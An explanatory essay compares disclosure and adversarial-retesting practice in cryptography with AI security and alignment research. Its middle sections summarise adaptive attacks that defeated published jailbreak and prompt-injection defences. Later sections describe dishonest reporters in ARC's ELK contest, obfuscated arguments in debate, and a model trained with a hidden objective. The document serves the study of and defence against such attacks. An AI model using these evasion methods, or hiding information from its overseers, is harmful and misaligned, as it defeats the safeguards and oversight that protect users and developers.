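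It was unclear whom to warn about an attack on SHA-1, a US standard hash function used in thousands of products. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, and it should be infeasible to find a collision, meaning two files with the same fingerprint. Chinese cryptographers published a theoretical attack on SHA-1 in 2005. In February 2017, researchers at CWI and Google produced the first collision, two different PDF files, after about 2^63 SHA-1 computations.

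The researchers announced the SHA-1 collision at once but planned to withhold their program for 90 days, in line with Google's policy. This was a sensible compromise, since every maker got the warning at the same time. But it held back less than it appeared to, because the two colliding files differ only near the beginning, and anyone can add the same data to the end of both to get another colliding pair. Within days people had written tools that used this to make new pairs of PDFs with different visible contents. Developers of the browser engine WebKit added the original pair to their own repository as a test, and the repository's software, which relied on SHA-1, stopped working properly.

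The Fiat-Shamir method raises the same difficulty. In an interactive proof, a verifier asks unpredictable questions, and a lying prover will almost certainly get one wrong. Fiat and Shamir replaced the verifier with a hash function. The prover hashes everything sent so far and treats the result as the next question. Many blockchain projects use such proofs to show that a computer processed a batch of transactions correctly, so a false proof could create money from nothing.

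Theorists already knew of artificial examples in which the method fails. In January 2025, Dmitry Khovratovich, Ron Rothblum and Lev Soukhanov posted an attack on ePrint against a kind of proof system that people actually use. They showed how to write a program for which a cheating prover can "prove" a false result, whichever hash function the system uses. The program computes the hash function, so it can work out the question in advance and prepare for it. An attacker still has to persuade others to accept proofs about this program, which gave projects some protection while they changed their designs. Many teams had built on the method, so a warning to all of them would have been hard to keep private.

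A flaw in a single blockchain can justify much more secrecy. In March 2018, a cryptographer at the company behind the currency Zcash found an error in a published proof system that would have let anyone create counterfeit coins undetected. The company told only a few people, removed a file that an attacker would have needed, and included the fix in an upgrade that October. It revealed the flaw in February 2019. If it had announced the error in March, an attacker might have exploited it before anyone could install a fix. But the company also misled its users about why the file was gone, and for months they traded a currency they could not properly assess.

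### Google's proof that it had an attack

In March 2026, researchers at Google and elsewhere tried to warn people about an attack without revealing it. A large quantum computer running Shor's algorithm would break the elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin and many other systems. Craig Gidney of Google had found a way to do this with about a tenth of the resources. He wanted to publish it, as he had with similar improvements, but others objected. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) thinks it possible, though not likely, that such computers will exist within years, and some companies may be unable to replace their cryptography by then.

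Babbush and colleagues say that blockchains are especially exposed because nobody can reverse a payment made with a forged signature. An old type of script that leaves the public key visible protects over 1.7 million bitcoins, and if their owners have died or lost their keys, no upgrade will move the coins to safety. The researchers published how large a quantum computer the attack needs but withheld the circuits, the sequences of operations the computer would run.

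Anyone can claim to have a better circuit, so the researchers added a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that a statement is true without revealing why. They began with a program that simulates a circuit on 9,024 inputs, checks the answers and counts the qubits and the Toffoli gates, a type of operation that takes a lot of resources. A second piece of software ran this program on the secret circuit and produced a short proof that the program had run correctly. The inputs came from a hash of the circuit, which stopped the researchers from choosing inputs that a faulty circuit happened to get right. This technique is closely related to the Fiat-Shamir method.

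The proof covered one repeated step of Shor's algorithm. Babbush and colleagues estimated from it that the whole attack needs at most 1,200 error-corrected qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, or 1,450 qubits and 70 million gates. A machine with hardware like Google's and fewer than half a million physical qubits could, after some preparation, find a key in about nine minutes. The cryptography firm Symbolic Software (2026) called the proof a reasonable answer to a problem with "no good precedent".

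Trail of Bits soon forged a proof by exploiting two errors in Google's program. The program failed to check that every operation in a circuit had a valid code, and a certain invalid code made the simulator perform a Toffoli gate without counting it. The program also let a circuit use the same qubit as input and output, which erased the qubit's value, although the reversible gates in these circuits can't erase values. The result was a valid proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates. The forgery didn't affect Google's scientific claims, and Babbush and colleagues posted a corrected version on ePrint on 15 April, two days before Trail of Bits published. But trusting the original proof had meant trusting the program, and outsiders found its errors only because Google had released the code.

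The secret lasted about two months. On 1 June, ePrint received Schrottenloher (2026), *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, which publicly describes circuits of similar size with slightly fewer Toffoli gates. Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and explained how he had done it. Four months before the announcement, Google's researchers had published a way to multiply numbers with fewer qubits, in a paper about an unrelated algorithm. Multiplication is also the most demanding part of the attack on elliptic curves, so a reader of both papers could work out the secret by combining them.

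Gidney had expected this. He no longer recommends such proofs and thinks researchers should just publish openly, because announcing a secret result attracts people to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Criminals and governments can also learn from a proof whom to pressure for the method.

### Publish, wait or say nothing

Supporters of immediate publication argue that an attacker may already know the flaw, and that users can protect themselves only if they know it too. Publication also pushes makers to act and lets others check the work. Babbush and Neven (2026) give the obvious objection in *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, which is that bad actors get an instruction manual. When Aaronson heard of Google's result, he thought of Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, who in 1940 calculated how much uranium a bomb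 would need and did not publish. The cryptographers he most respects rejected the comparison. They told him that they had decades of experience with the question and that "the answer is that you publish", even if this frightened people who still used vulnerable systems.

That experience is most relevant to attacks nobody can run yet, where users have time to react. It is less helpful to someone whose car key has a chip that can already be attacked. Waiting to publish makes sense in such cases if the maker can repair the product, and a deadline limits how long users remain uninformed. If nobody can repair the product, as with older YubiKeys, waiting mainly protects future customers.

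Delaying publication can also cause alarm. In November 2026, Anthropic showed several cryptographers and the US government a new attack on lattice-based encryption, found with an unreleased version of Claude. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the attack would need a quantum computer with at least 2^1000 qubits, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Researchers heard about the result after a mid-November workshop at MIT, and rumours spread that AI companies were hiding a disaster. Mediasat's *Cryptographers form a group to help respond if internet encryption is broken* (2026) reports that many of the rumours were about a fast way to factor large numbers, which would have broken RSA.

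Anthropic published on 30 November. A new group of 21 cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, had worked with the company on the review, according to the Hindustan Times article *Are AI models putting cryptography at risk?* The group found that the attack would take more computation than known attacks on the standard versions of Kyber and Dilithium. In *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, Knodel (2026) wishes that everyone had waited patiently for the disclosure, but people outside the review could not tell whether the disclosure concerned a curiosity or an emergency.

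Nobody could run the attack, so keeping it secret protected no users. Secrecy mainly allowed time to check the mathematics, which was still useful. Chen had posted his lattice algorithm in 2024 without such a review, and the public worried for eight days about a result that was wrong. Anthropic's result survived its review, but the public still worried. The new group plans to advise on how to disclose a break and whom to notify, which could help with a standard that has no single maker. At its launch, the group had not explained on its website how it would choose cases or whether it had any formal authority.

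Complete silence avoids the rumours if nobody talks, and governments have long managed it. Ivezic (2026), in *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, points out that in 1973 Clifford Cocks of GCHQ devised what became RSA, and that the agency kept his work secret until 1997. Ivezic, a consultant who sells advice on quantum security, expects companies to learn from Google's experience that only complete silence works. Google had given rivals a target, exact figures and a trail of earlier papers, all of which a company can withhold by publishing nothing. Ivezic has heard rumours that some companies are already withholding results, but says he cannot verify them.

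He still thinks the case for openness is stronger. Defenders plan their replacements from published estimates, and if the best results are secret, they may think they have more time than they do. Oratomic, a start-up, gave a similar reason for publishing its estimates in full on the same day as Google. Secrecy also helps fraudsters, who can claim to have broken RSA and say the law forbids them to explain how. Ivezic would ask them to factor a public RSA challenge number, a test that Schnorr never passed and that wouldn't reveal the method. Anyone who could do it would have to consider Gidney's warning about who might then come asking for the method.

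## How published defences for AI systems have fared under later attack

AI research comes closest to cryptanalysis in its work on defences, which are methods meant to stop people from fooling or misusing an AI system. Since 2017, small teams of outsiders have studied how individual published defences work and then attacked them. Nearly every defence they chose has failed at least partly. The first targets protected image-recognition programs, and the more recent ones protect language models.

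### Images that fool a classifier

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural one but that a neural network classifies differently. They measure the distance between two images by squaring the change in each pixel, adding up the squares and taking the square root. If the distance is small enough, a person still sees a truck in an altered photograph that the network classifies as an airplane.

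One early defence retrained the network with an extra class for adversarial images, so that it could flag them. Carlini and Wagner first tested it on handwritten digits altered to fool the original network, and it caught 98.5% of them. They then attacked the retrained network itself and succeeded every time, with changes to the digits that were on average only about 10% larger than in the first test.

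Both measurements are correct, but only the second involves an adaptive attack, which is designed against a particular defence by someone who knows how it works. Cryptographers routinely assume such an attacker. In machine learning, designers often ran older attacks against their new defence and reported that nearly all of them failed. This result is much weaker than it sounds, because those attacks weren't designed against the new defence, and a real attacker can change the attack.

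### Three rounds of retesting, 2017 to 2020

In an early retest, Carlini and Wagner examined ten detection methods from seven papers, all less than about a year old, and defeated every one. Against adaptive attacks, five of the methods gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple images. Later retests have repeated this pattern quite closely.

According to an article reproduced by Zeus News, the next retest came only three days after ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, announced its accepted papers for 2018. Anish Athalye, then a first-year graduate student at MIT, put up a web page claiming to have broken seven of the new defences. There was some academic argument over details, according to the article, but little over the main message.

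In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine accepted papers that proposed defences against images altered to fool a neural network. The standard attack calculates how a slight change to each pixel would affect the network's answer, changes the image slightly in the most damaging direction, and repeats. Seven of the nine defences made this calculation fail, for example by rounding the pixels or adding randomness. Images that fooled the network still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by searching in other ways. They circumvented six of the seven defences completely and one partly.

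One of the seven, thermometer encoding, converts each pixel into a string of ones and zeros. Combined with adversarial training, in which the network learns from adversarial images, it reportedly classified 80% of attacked images correctly. In the retest it classified 30% correctly, while adversarial training alone managed about half. The designers' own results had contained a warning, because an attack that used no knowledge of the defended network had reduced accuracy further, to 67%, and an attacker who knows more should always do at least as well. Another defence's designers had dismissed a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues ran it, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

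The two defences that held up were both forms of adversarial training, and they made more modest claims. The better one classified 47% of attacked images correctly. This was about the best anybody had managed for images, though a cipher that failed on half its messages would be useless. The paper reporting the attacks won a best paper award at ICML, another leading conference (Carlini 2018, *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*).

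*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that almost no defence papers tested adaptive attacks in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented all thirteen defences they chose from three top conferences. Before publishing, they wrote to all the designers and offered to share their code or examples. All but one team replied, and every team that replied accepted that the attacks worked.

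Carlini (2020) had expected the answer to his title, *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, to be an undeniable yes. Breaking the thirteen defences had taken two months. He was worried that they failed in the same way as the 2018 defences, even though their papers argued at length that they didn't have this flaw.

### Twelve defences for language models

Language models brought two new problems. In a jailbreak, the user gets a model to produce something its makers forbid, such as instructions for a weapon. In a prompt injection, a third party hides instructions in text, such as an email or a web page, that the model reads while doing a task for someone else. If the model can send messages or delete files, it may do so on the attacker's behalf.

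In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve defences against these attacks. The fourteen authors, most of them at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, used automated methods that generate an attack, test it on the defended system and use the result to try to improve the attack. They also held a contest for human attackers. They report success rates above 90% against most of the defences, the majority of which were originally reported to have rates near zero.

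Eight of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injections against agents, which are models that act through tools. Nasr and colleagues tested these eight on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. The table compares a standard attack from AgentDojo with the researchers' own adaptive search. The underlying model is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in every row except the last.

| Defence | What it does | Stock attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds | Ordinary tasks completed |
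|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | marks which text to trust | 28% | 99% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | repeats the user's request | 21% | 95% | 73% |
| PromptGuard | filters suspicious text | 26% | 94% | 72% |
| Model Armor | filters suspicious text | 28% | 90% | 59% |
| Protect AI | filters suspicious text | 15% | 90% | 39% |
| PIGuard | filters suspicious text | 0% | 71% | 39% |
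| MELON | reruns the agent without the user's request and compares | 0% | 89% | 58% |
| MetaSecAlign | retrains the model (Llama 3.3 70B) on attacks | 5% | 96% | 73% |

Several of these defences hardly stopped even the standard attack on Gemini, so the gap between apparent and real strength is clearest for PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign. PIGuard did best under adaptive attack, but an agent using it completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as an undefended one.

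Another measure of a defence is how much extra work it causes the attacker. Against undefended Gemini, the search typically needed 13 attempts to find its first success. With PIGuard it needed 46, counting only the cases where it succeeded, which was the most for any defence in the table that ran on Gemini. That is 3.5 times as many attempts, or less than two bits of added security in cryptographic terms.

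The other four defences did no better. The automated attacks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an optimized warning to the prompt, and every time against Circuit Breakers and StruQ, which both retrain the model. They also bypassed Data Sentinel, a detector that uses a hidden test phrase, every time. According to *Revisiting JBShield*, a 2026 paper about a different defence, Leo Schwinn and Simon Geisler had already broken Circuit Breakers with a 100% success rate by making only three changes to the attack used in its original evaluation.

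More than 500 people entered the human contest, which offered $20,000 in prizes. In each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. Most individual attempts failed. On one version of Gemini, MELON cut the share of successful submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, which would be useful protection against someone who tries once. But an attacker can usually try again, and if attempts were independent, 250 of them would have about a 63% chance of at least one success.

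The study's benchmarks differ between defences, so its figures can't be used to rank all twelve. The AgentDojo attacks ran once on each of 80 scenarios. The attackers had a large computing budget and generous access, including to the filters' confidence scores. Attacks succeeded less often against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini than against the other models, at rates between 47% and 81% depending on the defence. Nasr and colleagues believe a bigger budget would raise these rates too, but did not test this. According to *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), the paper had no confirmed acceptance after peer review as of April 2026.

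*The Attacker Moves Second* also left out defences in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Hidden instructions can't change such a plan, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. That is a sound reason for the omission, and the paper adds that such defences suit only a limited set of tasks. But five of its fourteen authors had helped design CaMeL, the best known of these defences, so it would be better if somebody else attacked it.

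### Retests in 2026

Later papers have found the same gap between stock and adaptive attacks. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports low success rates for stock attacks on PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign, but up to 50% for adaptive ones. The adaptive test covered only 40 cases, chosen because they were vulnerable, and the paper proposes a competing defence. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an AI attacker that learned from its failures made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only defence that held was ordinary program code that checked each answer before the user saw it, which let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easier to write for a known secret than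 for, say, harmful advice.

The most encouraging result also concerns a defence outside the model. Progent is a program that checks each action an agent wants to take against a list of permissions. Its designers had reported that it cut the success rate of injections from 39.9% to 1.0%. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested it with a different and rather weak model, and the rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically for Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. Narisetty and colleagues, who work at a security company, stress that they tried only one handmade attack, and not a stronger, optimized one. Persuasive text can't change what a list of permissions allows, so defences of this kind may plausibly last longer, but one small test isn't enough to show that they will.

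They also quote Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Opus 4.5 against an adaptive attacker, in which injections into coding tasks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, the rate would have reached 99% by the hundredth, so some targets must have been much harder than others.

Designers still test new defences in widely different ways. *SelfGrader* (2026) reports stable results against several adaptive attacks, all run by its own designers. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) has a section on adaptive attackers, but the test adds five standard patterns to existing jailbreaks without adjusting the patterns in response to the defence. The designers of RAISED (2026) tried an automated adaptive attack, which mostly failed to start because it found no successes to learn from. They wrote that "a failed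 optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness", and claim only that RAISED resists attacks chosen without knowledge of it.

### Compared with cryptanalysis

The early retesting depended on very few people. Nicholas Carlini took part in all four of the main studies from 2017 to 2025, and David Wagner and Florian Tramèr each took part in two. As in cryptography, some attackers are also designers. Wagner helped design StruQ and MetaSecAlign, two of the twelve defences broken in 2025, and Chawin Sitawarin, one of the attackers that year, had worked with him on StruQ. By 2026, start-ups and the designers of rival defences were also retesting published defences.

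The attacks came quickly by cryptographic standards. Judging by the publication dates that Nasr and colleagues cite, the twelve defences had been public for about three to twenty months, whereas SIKE's key exchange lasted eleven years and Rainbow seventeen. But a fast break doesn't necessarily mean that the community was attentive. The tools for breaking the thirteen defences of 2020 were already well known, so the defences' designers or referees could have found the problems before publication.

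Peer review gave little assurance that a defence would withstand later attack. All the defences in the 2018 and 2020 studies had been accepted at leading conferences, as had at least four of the twelve in the 2025 study. Carlini wrote in 2020 that each big conference received 50 to 100 defence papers, too many for the few referees who knew how to test one. He also pointed out that designers who break their own defence have nothing to publish. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluating the Robustness of Defenses to Adversarial Examples* (2019), he said that there were already several hundred defence papers and that most of the defences had been quickly broken.

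Across the four studies, 42 of 44 defences were at least partly broken, compared with 33 of the 69 schemes that NIST accepted in 2017. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because anyone could attack NIST's candidates, while the teams attacking AI defences chose their targets and left out some they expected to withstand attack, including two in 2018 that came with mathematical proofs. Still, the difference is large, and I would be surprised if selection explained all of it.

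Researchers in the two fields also state their claims differently. Designers of image defences named their conditions, for instance that no pixel may change by more than 8/256 of its range, and Athalye and colleagues attacked each defence under its own stated conditions. With language models, there is no obvious limit on what an attacker may write. Designers usually report what share of a particular set of attacks fails, without stating how much work an attack should need, so their claims include no equivalent of a security level. The claim for RAISED is at least precise, and an adaptive attack would not contradict anything its designers wrote, but users who face adaptive attackers would still be exposed.

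Attacks on image defences are easy to check, since anyone can run the altered pictures through the network and count the errors. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) relies on this to test whether AI agents can break image defences by themselves. For language models, the count often depends on another model that classifies answers as harmful or not, and an automated attacker can learn to fool that model instead of breaking the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand.

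## How often alignment proposals are attacked in public

The defences in those retests had to keep out human attackers. Alignment research has the wider aim of making an AI system do what its makers or users intend, even when it knows more than the people checking its work. One argument for bringing cryptographers' habits into this field is that alignment proposals rarely get adversarial follow-up, meaning later public work by outsiders who try to make a proposal fail. The best-known ideas do get it, sometimes within months. Nobody has properly counted how often the rest do, but the closest survey to such a count suggests that experimental tests by outsiders are uncommon.

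### Where the proposals appear

Researchers publish alignment methods as arXiv preprints, as posts on the discussion sites LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and in company reports. OpenAI puts much of its public safety work into the 60-page "system cards" that accompany its models, according to Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). The field has no single list like ePrint's. To cover one year, Arb's team collected more than 3,000 links from arXiv, forums, newsletters and Twitter, and kept 700 to 800.

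*An Alignment Journal*, written by the founders of a new alignment journal, says that posting work online is fast and a few papers get deep scrutiny, but less popular work often gets no thorough expert review. It says experts have little reason to provide one because universities don't give credit for informal reviews.

### A contest run by counterexample

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by Paul Christiano, invited the public to solve a problem it calls eliciting latent knowledge. In ARC's example, an AI guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. A second model, the reporter, takes the first one's internal state as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" An honest reporter bases its answers on the information in that state about the diamond. A dishonest one predicts what a person watching the camera would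 believe and gives that as its answer. If a thief tampers with the camera, the two reporters give different answers, but the people training the reporter can't tell which answer is right.

Entrants proposed ways to train the reporter to be honest. ARC then looked for a conceivable case in which the training would still produce the dishonest reporter, and gave a prize if the proposal survived every counterexample ARC had listed so far.

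One family of proposals would penalize any reporter whose answers jump when the first model's internal state changes only slightly. In the entrants' example, a thief hides the theft behind a screen showing a film of the untouched room. The thief puts the screen up in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, until at the tenth attempt it goes up between two camera frames. The real situation barely changes between the ninth attempt and the tenth, so an honest reporter's answers barely change either, while the dishonest reporter switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC replied that the first model might store its knowledge as sentences. Inserting the word "not" would then be a tiny change in the internal state but could represent a large change in the world, so the penalty would fall on the honest reporter.

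Other entrants wanted to reward a reporter whose answers help another AI with some task. ARC pointed out that a dishonest reporter could hide useful information in its choice of words, and gave the simplest versions only an honourable mention. Some entrants restricted how the reporter could word its answers. ARC could defeat those versions only by assuming that the reporter could hide information in details nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. It considered this a substantial extra assumption, so those proposals won prizes.

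ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. It had offered prizes of up to $50,000. Most proposals resembled ideas ARC had already considered, which helps explain how it could answer so many within weeks.

A counterexample of this kind is easier to produce than a cryptographic break, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) only had to describe a case, not run anything. ARC says in *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such cases may or may not come up in practice. The cases refute the claim that a strategy always works but don't show that it would fail on a real system. ARC also set the problem, attacked the answers and judged the results, and it admits that its standards shifted somewhat between the two halves of the contest. It did not publish all the entries, but its summary covers the main families, about 90%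 of submissions, so later researchers can at least look up why an approach failed.

### A method that found bananas

The clearest refutation of an alignment method came a year later. In December 2022 Collin Burns and three colleagues proposed contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tries to find out what a language model knows without relying on what it says. The researcher takes a question such as "Are cats mammals?" and gives the model two versions, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". While reading each version, the model computes long lists of numbers called activations. A probe, which is a simple formula, turns each list into a probability that the statement is true. Nobody tells the probe the right answers. The researcher adjusts it to make this quantity small, summed over all questions:

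(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

Here p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities for "Yes" and "No". The first term is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second term discourages the probe from giving 0.5 to everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 score 0.25. Burns and his colleagues argued that knowledge fits this pattern and that few other things inside a model do.

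Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can perfectly satisfy the loss used by contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method for finding what a language model knows without labelled data. Suppose half of the questions end with the word "Shed" and half with "Banana". A probe can give 1 to the "yes" version and 0 to the "no" version of every "Shed" question, and the reverse for every "Banana" question. Its loss is then zero, the best possible score, although it tracks only the last word and not whether the answer is true.

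The theorem shows that such probes exist but not that CCS would find them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They randomly added "Banana" or "Shed" to film reviews that CCS normally sorted well into positive and negative. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, no better than guessing. They trained 50 probes that differed only in their random starting values, and a substantial number identified the added word every time. When the text instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes' outputs matched her opinion regardless of the review. In a subtler test, Alice always gave wrong answers about companies because she disliked capitalism. The outputs of almost half the probes then matched her answers about companies but were still correct on other topics.

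These distractions were artificial, and one model was thrown off as clearly as the others only when Alice repeated her view several times. Farquhar and colleagues also concede that the probe may not have tracked Alice's beliefs and may just have checked whether two words matched. Even so, the original argument for CCS failed. Probes trained on questions with known answers worked well throughout, but CCS was invented for questions that only the model can answer, and people can't supply the answers needed to train a probe on those.

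The full refutation took a year, and others had raised parts of it earlier. In the month the method appeared, Robert Huben suggested in a forum post that a model that plays many characters might contain many truth-like patterns. By March 2023 Fabien Roger had constructed several probes that all scored well. In May Scott Emmons noticed in the original data that a standard statistical method that ignores the consistency rule did 97 to 98% as well as CCS. This is close to how cryptographers treat new proposals. Like cryptographers, Farquhar and colleagues also talked to the designer, and they thank Burns for discussing the work with them. It helped that Burns and his colleagues had given a precise reason why CCS should work, which others could try to disprove.

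### Debate and its hidden false step

Geoffrey Irving and others at OpenAI proposed debate in 2018, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question too hard for the human judge, in the hope that lies are harder to defend than the truth. In one version, debater A splits the question into smaller ones and answers each. Debater B picks an answer to challenge, and they repeat this until the judge can check what is left.

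In 2020 Beth Barnes, also at OpenAI, described a way for A to cheat, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose A claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large secret primes. A divides the possible factors into 100 ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. One of these claims is false, but finding it would mean making progress on factoring the number. B can show with a quick test that the number isn't prime, but can only guess which claim to challenge, and will be wrong 99 times out of 100. A doesn't know which claim is false either, so questioning A doesn't help.

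*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) proposed an answer about five years later. B estimates how likely each claim is to be true, here 99%, instead of having to find the false one, and A has to show that an estimate is wrong. A can't do this without knowing where the false claim is. If A tries the same trick one level down, B's estimate is off by at most 1/q², where q is the number of claims, or 1/10,000 in this example. The new protocol is meant to mitigate the problem and may not remove it in every case.

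Irving helped write this answer too. So the same small group proposed debate, found its main flaw and worked on the repair. They have been more critical of their own idea than most designers are of theirs, but outsiders have done little of this work. Arb Research lists only one critique of debate, from 2022.

### Sparse autoencoders in 2025

A sparse autoencoder is a tool for interpreting a model's activations, which are long lists of numbers. It rewrites each list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary, and researchers hope that each entry stands for a concept a person can recognise. Many researchers adopted the method in 2023, partly because one of the entries might stand for deception.

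*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues, tests these dictionaries on a practical task, detecting from a model's activations whether a text has some property. It reports that the autoencoders did better on some datasets but gave no consistent advantage over simpler methods. Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had invested heavily in autoencoders, soon published its own negative results and gave the work lower priority. Other papers on Arb's list report that autoencoders find apparently meaningful features in networks with random, untrained weights, and that two autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features.

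These tests were public and experimental, and they came only about a year and a half after the proposal, but they didn't settle the matter. Arb Research still lists 44 papers and posts on sparse autoencoders for 2025 and estimates that 50 to 100 people work on them full time. SIKE's designers had claimed a specific security level, which an attack could plainly beat. But nobody had stated how far a sparse autoencoder needed to outperform a simple method, so supporters can reasonably say that it is useful for something else.

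### What a survey of the field found

Arb Research divides the field into research agendas, each covering several papers with similar aims. Many entries have a line for critiques. The count below covers 61 agendas and excludes those on evaluating models.

| Critiques listed for the agenda | Agendas |
|---|---|
| At least one by outsiders | 31 |
| Only a self-critique, or "hard to find" | 2 |
| None | 28 |

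Six of the 28 belong to a larger group for which the survey lists general critiques. So outsiders have published some criticism of about half of the agendas. Judging by the titles, only about 14 of the 61 have a critique that reports an experiment. One of these critiques is an attack on defences that monitor a model's activations. Most of the other critiques are essays.

The survey is a rough guide, since its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and are not specialists in most of the subjects. They looked for critiques through citations, links between forum posts and manual searches, but left out most social media posts. In *Methodology*, they call technical critiques "somewhat rare" and say their own coverage is probably severely lacking. Counting whole agendas also makes follow-up look more common than it is, because one critique is enough for an agenda to count, even if nobody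 has tested dozens of its papers.

The table below lists eight prominent proposals from 2022 to 2025 and what outsiders had published about them by the end of November 2025, based on Arb's list and the cases above.

| Proposal | Response by outsiders |
|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search, 2022 | a theorem and experiments against it |
| Sparse autoencoders, 2023 | several experimental tests |
| Weak-to-strong generalization (a weaker model supervises a stronger one), 2023 | one experimental test and an essay |
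| Guaranteed-safe AI (mathematical guarantees about an AI's outputs), 2024 | essays by four critics |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning, 2025 | several experimental tests |
| Scientist AI (a model that predicts but doesn't act), 2025 | a forum comment and a discussion |
| Prover-estimator debate, 2025 | none listed |
| Inoculation prompting (asking for mild misbehaviour during training so that it doesn't spread), 2025 | none listed |

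Of the eight proposals, four have had an experimental test or a proof against them, two have had only arguments, and two have had no response. Those last two were less than six months old when the survey closed, so the lack of a response means little yet. Eight famous proposals can't represent the field, and obscure ones have presumably been attacked less often. But to judge whether alignment proposals rarely get adversarial follow-up, the right comparison is with ordinary schemes on ePrint, many of which also have no published attack, rather than with Rainbow and SIKE.

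The count also leaves out proposers' criticism of their own work. Max Harms, who had argued for building AI systems whose only goal is to accept correction, later published "Serious Flaws in CAST" about his own proposal. Such a post may be more useful than an outsider's essay to someone deciding whether to use a method, since its author knows the method best and has the least reason to exaggerate its flaws.

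### Whether comments count

Much criticism of alignment work appears in comments under forum posts. During the Alignment Research Center (ARC) contest, one entrant posted two rough proposals under ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*. ARC had told the entrant that its existing counterexamples were meant to cover both proposals, and the entrant wanted to know why. Such an exchange can improve an idea quickly, but anyone who later has the same idea would have to find the thread to learn from it.

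Comments can also correct errors. When *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* appeared on LessWrong, a reader complained that three paper titles in one entry seemed invented, as did a critique called "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage". The link to the critique was an obvious placeholder. The compilers updated the entry, and its line for critiques is now blank. The comment worked because anyone could check it in a minute by clicking the link.

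The same test seems right for comments in general. Emmons's observation about CCS was a forum post, but it included a figure that readers could verify from published data, so it should count as follow-up. Huben's post raised a good doubt that nobody could confirm until others ran experiments. Chen added a note to his lattice paper after readers told him about the error. But an alignment researcher who loses an argument in the comments can leave the original post unchanged, and readers then have to judge from a long thread who was right.

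### Auditing exercises and a new journal

In 2025 several groups began to organise tests instead of waiting for volunteers. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Some of them used sparse autoencoders, which is some evidence that the tool is useful despite its disappointing results on simpler tasks. An exercise like this has a known right answer, as a factoring challenge does, so it is clear whether a team succeeded. But it tests how well people can detect one planted fault, and a fault that arises by itself may be harder to find.

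That summer Anthropic and OpenAI also tested each other's models with their own alignment evaluations and published the results. As competitors, they had a motive to look hard for flaws. But both companies had to agree to the tests, which examined finished models rather than the methods that alignment researchers propose.

The Alignment Journal is meant to give researchers credit for checking such methods. In 2026 it named eight senior editors, began inviting selected authors to submit papers, and planned to open to everyone in October. In its first announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, it promised to pay reviewers, name them, and have them write a summary of each paper. Reviewers should point out in the summary if the authors haven't shared code or data that others would need.

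The journal's editors say they want more negative results, including counterexamples to claimed guarantees and refutations of published work. Farquhar and colleagues' theorem would fit well. But they want claims that would still matter if the particular model or dataset disappeared, and they reject "attack and defense results that do not engage with theory" without review. The tests of sparse autoencoders might not qualify, nor would many of the attacks that defeated published defences, unless their authors could draw a more general conclusion from them.

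## Would an attack-first publishing culture work for alignment?

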